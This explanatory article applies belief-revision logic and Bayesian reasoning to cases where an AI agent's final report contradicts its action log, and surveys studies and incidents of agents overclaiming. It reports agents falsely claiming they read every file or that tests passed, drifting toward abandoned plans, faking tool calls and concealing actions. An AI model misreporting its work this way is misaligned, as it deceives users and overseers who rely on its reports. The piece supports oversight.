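# How an overseer should revise beliefs when an AI model's report contradicts the record

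## The situation: a report, a record and the assumptions that join them

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, with little human help. When it stops, it usually writes a message about what it did, while the software around it keeps a separate record of its actions. The overseer, the person or program that supervises the agent, therefore has two accounts of the same work, and they sometimes conflict. Logicians and philosophers have studied conflicts of this general kind for decades. They call the subject belief revision, the theory of which beliefs to add and which to give up when new information contradicts what one already believes.

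Suppose a developer asks an agent to review twelve files. The agent states in its final message that it read all twelve, but the log shows reads of only nine. Before relying on the review, the developer has to decide what to believe about the other three files, the log and the agent.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) documented the same thing on a larger scale in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave agents collections of 100 to 519 files to review and compared each agent's claims with a transcript of its actions. In one run, Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, wrote that it had read all of roughly 100 configuration files, but it had received content from only 78. The single defect the researchers had planted was in one of the other 22, and the review missed it.

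### Who writes the log and who writes the report

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical agent as a language model inside a scaffold, meaning the tools, prompts and feedback loops that surround it. The agent works in a loop. At each step, the model produces text that often contains a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for a single action, such as opening a file, running a command or searching the web. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. The loop ends when the model stops on its own or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

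The log lists tool calls and their results. Code in the scaffold writes it through wrappers and hooks that record each call as it happens, which Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) call instrumentation in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*. In the format that *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes, a tool call produces one entry with its arguments and, once it has finished, a second entry with the same identifier. A request with no matching result is therefore evidence only of an attempt.

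The model writes the reasoning text and the report. The reasoning text is the working it produces before it acts, such as a plan or a comment on the last result. The report is what it tells the overseer about its own work, usually in the final message. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) calls the plan and the report "narration" and contrasts them with the log, which the agent does not compose. The log is useful as a check for that reason. The trace of a run consists of the log, the reasoning text and the final state of the files.

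Other authors use these words more loosely. Wang and colleagues include the model's messages in the log, and *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) uses "trace" for whatever the interface shows the user. The looser usage can hide the difference between reading the log and reading a display that describes and summarises the agent's steps. One participant in the 2026 study was ordering food through Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent operates a web browser. The participant read on the screen that three items were in the cart and believed it, but the cart in the browser held two.

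### Why the overseer often reads only the report

An overseer can usually open the log, but reading it takes time. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers rarely watched an agent at work, and most never sought out its reasoning. Afterwards they relied on test results, plans and quick looks at the agent's summary of its changes. One exception was a participant whose code had to fit into a larger system, and who read and approved every line. The developers gave their agents fairly small tasks, and overseers are probably more tempted to skim when tasks are long.

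Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined more than five thousand coding sessions. The median session had 59 tool calls, and the median report contained four claims. On average, a report covered about one action in eleven. Reports have to leave some actions out, since one that included every action would be as long as the log. But a reader who has only those four claims can't tell that three files are missing.

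Better displays have had limited benefits. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redesigned the Magentic-UI interface and tested it with twelve people, who found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right.

An automated overseer can handle long logs, but it can misjudge what it reads. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model decide whether the log supported certain claims, then coded 99 of those claims by hand. The model accepted 67% of the 99, while the researchers accepted 36%. They decided not to base conclusions on the model's verdicts. An overseer who learns that a program has "checked the report against the log" should ask how that program was tested.

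### Four sentences that cannot all be true

Nothing in the report and the log contradicts anything else until someone draws conclusions from them. An agent can write "I read all twelve files" while a log contains nine reads; both are facts about pieces of text. The clash comes from linking assumptions, the beliefs that take an overseer from a record to a fact about the world. Let *a* stand for "the agent read all twelve files". The overseer then holds four sentences:

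- *r*: the agent reported that it read all twelve.
- *r → a*: if the agent reported this, it did it.
- *l*: the log shows reads of nine files only.
- *l → ¬a*: if the log shows nine only, the agent did not read all twelve.

Together, *r* and *r → a* imply that the agent read all twelve files, but *l* and *l → ¬a* imply that it did not, so the four are inconsistent. Any three of them are consistent, because there is a possible situation in which all three hold. For instance, the three other than *r → a* all hold if the agent read nine files and reported twelve.

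Any three of the four sentences imply that the other is false, so an overseer who gives one up is also judging what went wrong. For example, an overseer who keeps *r*, *l* and *l → ¬a* has to conclude that the agent reported doing the reading but did not do it, which is the negation of *r → a*.

| Sentence given up | Diagnosis | What the other three imply |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | Misread report | The agent did not read all twelve |
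| *r → a* | False report | The agent did not read all twelve |
| *l* | Corrupted log | The agent read all twelve |
| *l → ¬a* | Incomplete log | The agent read all twelve |

**Misread report.** The overseer attributes to the agent a claim it never made. In one run that Smyth and colleagues describe, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it had "cross-checked" 240 files of mathematical proofs, of which it had opened 21. A hurried reader would take that as a claim to have read them all. The researchers classed it as an omission, meaning that the report failed to disclose a gap in the work but said nothing false about it. The line between a false claim and an omission is blurry even on a careful reading. The researchers had a language model classify each of 774 incomplete reviews eight times, and all eight classifications agreed for 705 of them. For 43 of the other 69, the disagreement was over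 whether the agent had claimed full coverage or had only failed to mention the gap.

The word "read" can be ambiguous in the same way. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol reported that it had read all 240 proofs, but it had received only 57% of the lines, including some from every file. The claim is true if reading a file means opening it and false if it means reading to the end. The four sentences conflict only if *a* means the same thing in both linking assumptions, so an overseer should check whether it does before looking for anyone at fault.

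**False report.** The agent made the claim and the claim is wrong. When the log shows that the agent did not do the work it reported, the report is an overclaim. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich give the example of an agent that reported "All tests pass" after searching through test files without running any tests. The falsehood alone does not show whether the agent was mistaken or lying.

**Corrupted log.** The software recorded twelve reads, but the log the overseer sees is missing some of them because the file broke off early, was converted badly, or was altered. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation group METR into an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigation found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. Faked calls add entries to a record, but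 in the twelve-file case entries would have to be missing. The incident is therefore better evidence that agents may tamper with records than that this particular fault is likely.

**Incomplete log.** The log is accurate but omits some of what the agent did. This is perhaps the easiest diagnosis to overlook. Many agents can hand part of a job to subagents, and the command-line tools that Smyth and colleagues tested keep subagents' activity in different places, so the researchers had to collect those separate records before they could count anything. They also searched all the tool results for lines unique to each file, because counting calls to the file-opening tool would have missed files whose contents arrived through a search or a shell command.

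Crashes can also leave gaps in the record. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a program that requests a merge from a code-hosting service, receives confirmation, and crashes before recording that the step is complete. Jarmak concludes that a missing completion record does not show whether the work took place. Her examples concern changes to outside systems, but a crash could leave a file read unrecorded in the same way.

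An overseer who is unsure which linking assumption to drop may also suspend both. The two assumptions cannot both be false, since *r → a* fails only if the agent did not read all the files and *l → ¬a* fails only if it did. Suspending both leaves *r* and *l*, which are compatible and imply nothing about whether the agent read all the files. The overseer can coherently stop there for a while, but this does not help the developer decide whether to use the review.

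### Three questions in one

The overseer is asking what happened, how good the log is, and what the agent is like. The table shows why these questions need separate answers. "Misread report" and "false report" do not differ on what happened to the files, but only a false report counts against the agent's accuracy. "Corrupted log" and "incomplete log" do not differ on what happened to the files either, but they call for different repairs.

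The four sentences do not fully capture even the quality of the log. Suppose the agent read ten of the twelve files, the tenth through a subagent whose activity is stored elsewhere. The log is incomplete, but *l → ¬a* is still true because the agent did not read all twelve. An overseer who relies on that conditional reaches the right conclusion from a defective record. If the agent later read all twelve files, three of them through subagents, the same defect would make an accurate report look false.

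The three answers also differ in scope. Whether the agent read the last three files concerns one run, and the developer can often deal with it by having the agent read them now. A log that leaves out subagents will do so in every run that uses them, whichever model is working. A judgment about the agent affects how an overseer should treat its future reports, including those that have no log. For actions that are harder to repeat than reading, such as a payment, Jarmak recommends marking the action "unknown", rather than "done" or "not done", until someone has inspected the outside system.

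### The formal tools and where they come from

The theories used here all began outside the study of AI agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) traces belief revision to two lines of research that came together in the 1980s: computer scientists' work on updating databases, and philosophers' work on how scientific theories and rational beliefs change. The standard theory, called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, dates from 1985, and two of the three had earlier studied changes in legal codes. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) lists databases and multi-agent systems, in which several programs interact, among the theory's applications. *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (2026) cites philosophical work on belief alongside work on language-model agents, so the two fields have some contact. But applying the theories to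 an overseer who compares an agent's report with its log is an extension made here, and the results below about logic and probability do not come with evidence that they improve oversight.

Belief revision represents what someone believes as sentences, in one of two ways. A **belief set** contains everything that follows logically from it. A **belief base** contains only sentences held in their own right, such as the four above. Before seeing the log, a developer with the base {*r*, *r → a*} believes *a* only as a consequence of those two sentences. If the developer learns that the agent never made the claim, *a* loses its support and the developer gives it up. A colleague who watched the agent open all twelve files holds *a* independently and keeps it, even though the two people's belief sets could have been identical beforehand. *From Doyle to AGM* reports a standing criticism of the AGM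 theory that a belief set doesn't record where a belief came from, which an overseer with two sources needs to know.

**Explosion** is the rule of classical logic that every sentence follows from a contradiction. Suppose the overseer accepts both *a* and *¬a*. From *a* it follows that either the agent read all twelve files or it deleted the customer database. Since *¬a* rules out the reading, the agent deleted the database. The same steps would prove any other sentence. There is therefore only one inconsistent belief set, which contains every sentence in the language, while inconsistent belief bases can differ from one another and still show which sentences conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) covers logics that reject explosion, and one motive it gives is the need for a computer to answer queries using data from several conflicting sources.

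Probability theory replaces acceptance and rejection with degrees of confidence. The **likelihood ratio** is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, states how to use it:

P(H | E) / P(¬H | E) = [P(H) / P(¬H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | ¬H)]

The odds on hypothesis H after seeing evidence E equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Smyth and colleagues found that agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when all the lines needed to identify it had reached them, and 1.8% of the time otherwise, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 46 (calculated here). As a rough example, if an overseer assumes even odds that the agent read those lines, finding the defect in the review raises the odds to about 46 to 1. If the review omits the defect, the ratio is 16.8 to 98.2, and the odds fall to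 about 1 to 6. The percentages pool many models and tasks, so an overseer should not apply them unchanged to a particular agent. They still illustrate that the contents of the review can be evidence about what the agent read, even when the overseer trusts neither the report's account of the work nor the log.

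## How often agents' reports contradict their logs

Estimates of how often an agent's report conflicts with its log range from about one training episode in 500 to more than one file review in three. Tasks and counting rules differ so much between studies that no single rate fits all agents. The most detailed measurement comes from OverclaimBench, a test suite that Smyth and colleagues built to study file reviews. Other researchers have used recordings of developers' ordinary work, developers' complaints, collections of incidents and AI companies' own monitoring.

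### OverclaimBench

The suite has five tasks. In each, the agent must review a collection of files and write a one-page brief.

| Task | Files | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores and returns full card numbers |
| Review of an infrastructure configuration | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm has its response switched off |
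| Release check on a payments service | 221 | 4 | A batch operation checks permission for the first account only |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | A proof step is wrong |
| Planning a software team's next work period | 519 | 3 | A backup job signals success while failing |

The prompts include a request for the agent to state how it scoped its review, and they contain no pressure to cheat or conceal anything. The largest collection fills 76% of the smallest context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) among the proprietary models in the study, so these models did not leave files unopened for lack of room.

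Smyth and colleagues tested twelve models. Eight were proprietary versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, each running in its maker's command-line tool. The other four were open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and these ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code tasks. This left 1,140 runs.

The researchers count a file as "touched" if a tool result gave the agent at least one line that appears in no other file. A filename alone does not count. The test is lenient because one line is enough, even if the file has hundreds. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% received less than half of the lines, and only 19.3% of all runs received every line, so a stricter test would have found many more incomplete reviews.

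A program does this counting without a language model and labels a run complete if it touched every file. Claude Opus 4.8 judges the rest. It receives the agent's final message, any saved report and a list of the files the agent did and didn't touch, then decides whether the agent admitted the gap, didn't mention it or claimed a complete review. The judge doesn't have to work out what the agent did, so its job is easier than that of the automated claim checker that failed when Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared it with hand coding. Its verdicts are also stable when repeated, but a human reader might still disagree with them.

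| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All files touched | 366 | 32.1% | – |
| Admission | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Omission | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Explicit overclaim | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. Smyth and colleagues call a report of an incomplete review "misleading" if it contains an omission or an overclaim. Of the incomplete runs, 80.4% had a misleading report, with a range of 59% to 96% depending on the model.

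However, only the overclaims contradict the log. In one release check, GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file does not show the agent its contents. On this benchmark, reports contradicted logs in 35.9% of runs, while the 80.4% figure measures something broader.

An overseer who reads "I reviewed every file" needs a different rate, the share of such claims that are false. In the published counts, 409 runs made the claim falsely and at most 366 could have made it truthfully, so at least 53% of these claims were false (calculated here).

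When an agent claims a complete review, the overseer learns little about how much it left unread. Such claims were roughly as common among agents that had seen under a tenth of the material as among agents that had seen almost everything. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one proof out of 240 and wrote that it had read them all in full. Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of the payments service's 221 modules and wrote that it had read all of them, "not a sample". Agents sometimes disclosed what they had not read. In one proof review, Opus 5 wrote that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and it named 113 unread proofs as the main gap in its account.

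These rates come from long, tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and scattered the evidence across files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behavior. They refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. An overseer who asks an agent to read only three files shouldn't expect a third of its reports to be false.

### What the false claims concealed

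Overclaiming runs served the user worse, missing planted defects about 1.8 times as often as runs that touched every file. Smyth and colleagues scored every run on every defect in its task. Overclaiming runs missed 720 of 1,237 defects (58.2%), while runs that touched every file missed 342 of 1,055 (32.4%).

Runs that admitted their gaps missed 76.8% of defects, more than any other group, so these results don't show that overclaiming makes a review worse. The high miss rate is probably partly because admissions were common in the proof task, where the defects were hard to spot. But an overclaim hides the gaps from the developer. A developer who knows that 113 proofs are unread can have someone read them, but has no reason to do so if they believe the agent read everything.

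Agents that opened every file still missed almost a third of the defects. Sometimes the agent had never received the relevant lines, but Smyth and colleagues also found agents that received the defective text and reported that it was sound. They gave a model a single proof file with a faulty step and asked it to certify the proof. When the model did so, it restated the step correctly without mentioning the change, and wrote that it had checked the argument line by line. The log of such a run would show that the model had opened the right file, but not whether it had checked the contents, so an overseer who finds no conflict between report and log has still learned little about how well the model checked.

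### Sharing the work among subagents

If agents skip files because the job is long, dividing it among subagents might help. Smyth and colleagues tested this with three Claude models and three GPT models in another 1,200 runs. In half of the runs, they prompted the agent to give substantial parts of the review to subagents, and in the other half to do everything itself. The table shows how many of the 600 runs in each half had each outcome, calculated here from the published percentages.

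| Outcome | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| All files touched | 258 | 405 |
| Admission | 66 | 12 |
| Omission | 69 | 85 |
| Explicit overclaim | 207 | 98 |

Delegation improved the reviews. Agents found 69.6% of the planted defects with subagents and 49.9% without them, and the number of overclaims fell by more than half. But the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, because agents almost stopped admitting gaps. The rise came from the Claude models, as the GPT models rarely disclosed a gap under either instruction.

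An overseer of a delegating agent should therefore expect fewer gaps, but very little warning about those that remain. One possible reason is that the main agent often relies on what its subagents tell it. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them. A false claim in the final report may then have come from a subagent.

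### Reports from real developer sessions

OverclaimBench uses tasks that researchers invented. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich instead analyzed 5,851 sessions that developers had recorded while working on their own projects. The sessions come from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of interactions with coding agents, and contain 355,942 tool calls.

For each session, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the agent's stated plan, the log, and the final report. Prose can't be compared directly with tool calls, so they translated all three into sequences of six types of action: reading, writing, running commands, using the network, organizing work, and everything else.

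Their first measure is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to. It averaged 90.6%, so the reports referred to only about one action in eleven. They call this measure "omission", but they use the word more broadly than OverclaimBench does, since a summary can leave out a file read without hiding any gap in the work.

The second measure, recoverability, is how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report. A language model received only the report and listed the types of action it implied. The researchers then scored the list against the log using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the list omits actions or includes extra ones. The average was 0.20. This is evidence that the reports leave out much of the log, but it does not show that they are false, because short reports score badly even when they are accurate. In the typical case mentioned earlier,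 a report makes four claims about a session of 59 actions. If all four claims were true and each described one action, the score would be 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or about 0.13 (calculated here).

The study provides no usable rate of false claims because its automated checker was unreliable, but it does include some clear cases. One agent reported that it had created a pull request, which is a proposal to merge code changes, but the log showed it only inspecting test runs and reading files. About 32% of the claims concerned outcomes, such as a bug being fixed, and these are harder to settle from a log because a record of an edit doesn't show whether the edit worked.

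Omissions from a report were also a weak predictor of whether the developer would later change or remove the agent's code. The share of actions left out was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer did so than in other sessions.

### Drift towards the plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether a report resembles what the agent planned more than what it did. Let *P*, *L* and *R* be the action sequences of the plan, the log and the report, and let |*P*| be the length of *P*. LCS(*X*, *Y*) is the length of the longest series of actions that appears in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. The two measures are:

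Divergence = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) / |*P*|

Repair = LCS(*R*, *P*) / |*R*| − LCS(*R*, *L*) / |*R*|

Divergence is 0 when the agent carried out every planned step in order. Repair is positive when the report matches the plan better than it matches the log. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file, edits it and reads it again, then reports that it read, edited and tested. Divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 1/3. The report matches the whole plan but only two thirds of the log, so repair is also 1/3.

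Across the 2,327 sessions that had all three records, the median repair was exactly 0, so reports did not generally lean towards the plan. But repair rose with divergence. In a regression, sessions that shared no steps with their plan scored about 0.77 higher on repair than sessions that followed it completely. In the most divergent sessions, the typical report was closer to the abandoned plan than to the log.

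Some of this rise follows from how the measures are defined. When an agent follows its plan completely, the log contains the whole plan in order, so any match between the report and the plan is also a match between the report and the log. Repair then cannot be above 0, whatever the agent writes. The positive median among the most divergent sessions is better evidence, because the definitions do not force it. Even that result concerns only the types and order of actions, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion about intent.

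The finding still matters to an overseer who might treat the plan as independent evidence. A report's agreement with the plan only weakly supports the report, because the agent wrote both and may have described in the report the work it meant to do.

### False reports that developers noticed

For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model search 20,574 real sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. In a second pass, the model discarded episodes that the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

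Inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the episodes. Typically, the agent announced success too early, describing a feature as working or an upload as finished when the developer's next message showed otherwise. The percentage is a share of episodes rather than sessions, and many sessions had no episodes. Even if the 3,640 or so episodes of inaccurate self-reporting all came from different sessions, fewer than 18% of sessions would contain one (calculated here).

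The true number of false reports could be much higher, because developers can object only to the ones they notice. But some of these episodes are not conflicts between a report and a log. If an agent writes that a button works and the developer finds that it doesn't, the log may not show whether the button worked. The study is also not fully independent of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's, since 5,785 of its sessions come from *SWE-chat*.

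Tang and colleagues found that inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of misalignment episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. The overall rate of misalignment fell over the same period, so false reports did not necessarily become more common. When they analyzed code-editor and command-line sessions separately, the growth in share was not statistically significant in either group. False reports made up a larger share of episodes on the command line than in code editors, and command-line sessions became more common over the period, which may account for some of the trend.

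### Incidents and company figures

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps that clearly went against the user's intention. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents, mostly Anthropic's, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. In 25 cases, the agent exceeded its task and tried to conceal something, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

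The collection can't show how often agents' reports contradict their logs, because METR picked the most interesting cases from its own tests, which had produced more than 100 cheating solutions, and depends on companies to notice and disclose the rest. No agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its transcript, so a routine check of the logs could have caught every case. The faked tool calls in the Hugging Face incident are a reason not to assume that this will always be true.

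AI companies publish their own figures in system cards, which describe a model's testing and risks at its release. The clearest are in Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. An automated classifier screened training episodes for final reports that contradicted what the model had done. On training tasks shared by several models, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, the oldest model compared, and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. The rate for Claude Fable 5 was 0.20% across that model's full range of training tasks.

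On OverclaimBench, Fable 5 overclaimed in 39% of runs, nearly 200 times as often. Both figures can be right because they come from different measures and tasks. Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so it misses some false reports. The training episodes also covered many kinds of task, while OverclaimBench consists entirely of long reviews in which skipping files is easy. An overseer who used either figure in a different setting could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

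Anthropic also scores "false completion claims", in which a model says a task is complete, successful or verified when it is not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, describes about 3,200 sessions in which one model staged simulated situations for the model under test and another scored its behavior. Opus 5 misled users about as often as earlier models or less. In the September audit, with about 4,100 sessions, Mythos 5.1 made fewer false completion claims than its predecessors. Both results are average scores over every scenario, including many in which the problem could hardly arise, so they are useful for comparing models but don't show how often the problem occurs.

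Anthropic also monitored its internal use of Opus 5 and found that fewer than 0.01% of completions contained answers that were seriously misleading about the computation that produced them. A completion is a single output, and a long task can involve many, so this figure isn't comparable with a rate per task.

Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI evaluated it for misaligned behavior in coding tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks came from OpenAI employees' real work, and the highest rate in the company's chart was about 0.25%. The chart covers several kinds of misbehavior, so the figure is not a rate of false reports.

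### The log as the standard of truth

Nearly all of this evidence concerns coding agents. Even OverclaimBench's proof and planning tasks ran in tools made for programmers. The reason is partly practical. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for sessions from other kinds of work and rejected one large collection because it stored the agent's taps and screen positions but none of its prose, which left no report to compare with the log. It is still unknown whether agents that book travel or handle invoices overclaim at similar rates.

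Researchers who compare reports with logs also assume from the start that the logs are correct. In terms of the four sentences about the twelve files, they keep *l* and *l → ¬a* and count each conflict as a failure of *r → a*. This is reasonable when the aim is to measure agents. But an overseer can't decide whether to believe a log or a report on the grounds that reports often contradict logs.

OverclaimBench offers some independent evidence that its logs captured most of what the agents read. If the logs had missed much of it, agents would often have reported defects in text they had apparently never received in full, but this happened only 1.8% of the time. This evidence supports only logs as complete as these. Without the subagents' separate records, many of the 405 complete reviews in the delegation experiment would have seemed to skip files, and the researchers would have counted accurate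 claims of full coverage as overclaims.

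## Accepting, rejecting or partly accepting the report

The AGM theory represents an overseer's beliefs by a belief set *K*, which includes all their logical consequences. Nobody believes every consequence of their beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted *K* as everything a person is committed to believing. The theory describes how *K* should change when the overseer learns a sentence *p*, such as "the agent read all twelve files".

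### Expansion, contraction and revision

**Expansion**, written *K* + *p*, adds *p* to *K* and removes nothing. Formally, *K* + *p* = Cn(*K* ∪ {*p*}), where Cn(*X*) is the set of all logical consequences of *X*. Expansion is safe only when *p* is consistent with *K*, because a contradiction produces explosion.

**Contraction**, *K* ÷ *p*, removes *p* from *K*. Deleting *p* alone isn't enough, because other beliefs may still imply it. An overseer who believes *r* and *r → a* can't give up *a* without also giving up *r* or *r → a*. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson list the largest subsets of *K* that do not imply *p*, select the best, and keep only what the selected subsets share. An overseer with no preference between *r* and *r → a* selects some subsets that keep *r* and others that keep *r → a*, and so loses both.

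**Revision**, *K* ∗ *p*, adds *p* and keeps the result consistent. The Levi identity defines it through the other two operations:

*K* ∗ *p* = (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*

The overseer first makes room for *p* by giving up its negation, then adds *p*. Revision of this kind satisfies six basic postulates.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | *K* ∗ *p* = Cn(*K* ∗ *p*) | The new beliefs include all their own consequences |
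| Success | *p* ∈ *K* ∗ *p* | The overseer accepts the new information |
| Inclusion | *K* ∗ *p* ⊆ *K* + *p* | The overseer adds nothing that *p* and the old beliefs do not imply |
| Vacuity | If ¬*p* ∉ *K*, then *K* ∗ *p* = *K* + *p* | If *p* is compatible with the old beliefs, the overseer gives up nothing |
| Consistency | If *p* is consistent, so is *K* ∗ *p* | Consistent information never leads to contradictory beliefs |
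| Extensionality | If *p* and *q* are logically equivalent, then *K* ∗ *p* = *K* ∗ *q* | Only the content of the information matters, not its wording |

Conversely, any operation that satisfies all six is a contraction of the kind just described followed by an expansion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Success the most controversial of the six, and Success causes problems as soon as an overseer has two sources.

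### The last message decides

Suppose an overseer with no prior opinion takes each message at face value. The report provides the sentence *a*, "the agent read all twelve files", and the log provides *¬a*. If the overseer reads the report first, they add *a*. When they then read the log, Success requires them to accept *¬a* and Consistency requires them to drop *a*. If they read the log first, the same steps leave them believing *a*. Their final belief therefore depends only on which message they read last.

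This argument uses only Success and Consistency, so a cleverer method of contraction would not help. Reading both messages at once would not help either, because Success would then require the overseer to accept the contradiction *a* ∧ *¬a*, and therefore every other sentence.

Reading order is often an accident of how the overseer works. A developer who reads the final message and then opens the log ends up believing the log. An automated monitor that reads a transcript from the beginning reaches the report after the tool calls, so it ends up believing the report. An overseer who reads only the report must also believe it, since nothing in *K* contradicts it.

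An overseer can be right to let the latest message decide if the world has changed since the earlier evidence. The Encyclopedia distinguishes revision, which corrects beliefs about a fixed situation, from updating, which records a change. Suppose the log shows nine reads, the overseer asks the agent to read the other three files, and the agent then reports that it has read all twelve. This report describes a later moment and doesn't contradict the log. An overseer who treated it as a correction would wrongly conclude that the agent's original claim had been true. The overseer can avoid this mistake by attaching a time to each sentence. The overseer may still doubt that the three extra reads took place, and *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (2026) describes a form of updating that need not accept every reported change in full.

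### Revising by the fact that the agent made the report

The overseer can instead learn *r*, that the agent reported reading all twelve files, and *l*, that the log shows it reading only nine. These are compatible, so the overseer can accept them as the single sentence *r* ∧ *l*. The Success postulate then ensures that the overseer believes both observations, and it makes no difference whether the overseer reads the report or the log first. Together, the observations conflict with the linking assumptions *r → a* and *l → ¬a*, so the overseer must give up at least one of those assumptions.

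The six postulates do not determine whether the overseer should believe the report. Once *r* and *l* are fixed, the only open question is whether the agent read all twelve files (*a*). The overseer's old beliefs rule out both answers, since *r → a* excludes "no" and *l → ¬a* excludes "yes". The postulates require only that the revised beliefs leave at least one answer possible, so the overseer can believe *a*, believe *¬a* or suspend judgment without violating any of them. To choose between these outcomes, the overseer needs an entrenchment ordering, which ranks the linking assumptions by how reluctantly to give them up.

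The overseer should take in *r* and *l* together. If the overseer learns *r* first and *l* later, Success guarantees only that *l* is accepted, and the overseer could restore consistency by deciding that the agent never made the claim. That is sometimes correct, but the overseer should reach that conclusion by rereading the report.

In *Belief Revision Theory*, Lin finds the same choice between content and testimony in a dispute over an example by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. In the example, witnesses of differing reliability report how two coins landed, and a later witness contradicts an earlier one. Stalnaker treats "the coin landed heads" as the information received. A defender of the rule he criticizes can reply that the information was only that a witness said so, which the later testimony doesn't contradict.

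Lin warns that this reply leads to a slippery slope. If "the coin landed heads" is too much to count as information, perhaps "the witness said that the coin landed heads" is too much as well, and the only information is that the witness uttered certain words. This further step is useful to an overseer, who can record an ambiguous phrase such as Gemini's "cross-checked" word for word and revisit its interpretation later.

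Lin worries that such cautious inputs would hardly ever contradict one another, so a theory of repeated revision would have little use. An overseer can probably accept that. The conflict over the twelve files remains, but it is now between linking assumptions that the overseer can investigate, for instance by looking for subagents' records.

### Two overseers with the same beliefs

Because a belief set doesn't record where a belief came from, two people with the same belief set may need to respond differently to the same news. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for the steel industry and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob infers the second from the first, because he believes that Ms. Smith will vote for the subsidy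 if and only if her party supports it. Abe's two beliefs also imply that "if and only if" statement, so he and Bob have the same belief set. When both learn that the party will not support the subsidy, Abe still believes that Ms. Smith will vote for it, but Bob concludes that she will not.

Two overseers can hold the same beliefs but revise them differently when they learn the same fact. Suppose both believe that the agent read file 12 and that the log has an entry for it. One has seen the entry. The other has not opened the log but assumes that it lists exactly the files the agent read. Both then learn that the agent never read file 12. The first still believes that the entry exists and now has something to investigate, perhaps a request that never received a result. The second infers that there is no entry and has no reason to look for a fault.

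AGM theorists can handle such cases by giving the two people different rules for selecting what to keep, but this puts the difference in the selection rule rather than in their beliefs.

Belief bases avoid this, and they also let an overseer postpone choosing what to give up. An overseer using a belief set must remove *¬p* before adding *p* to avoid explosion, but one using a base can add *p* first, see which sentences conflict, and then remove something. The Encyclopedia calls this external revision, and it resembles comparing the report with the log before deciding.

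### Rejecting the report

External revision still keeps the new sentence in the end. **Semi-revision** drops that guarantee. The overseer adds *p* to a belief base *A* and restores consistency by removing either *p* or some of the older sentences:

*A* ? *p* = (*A* ∪ {*p*})!

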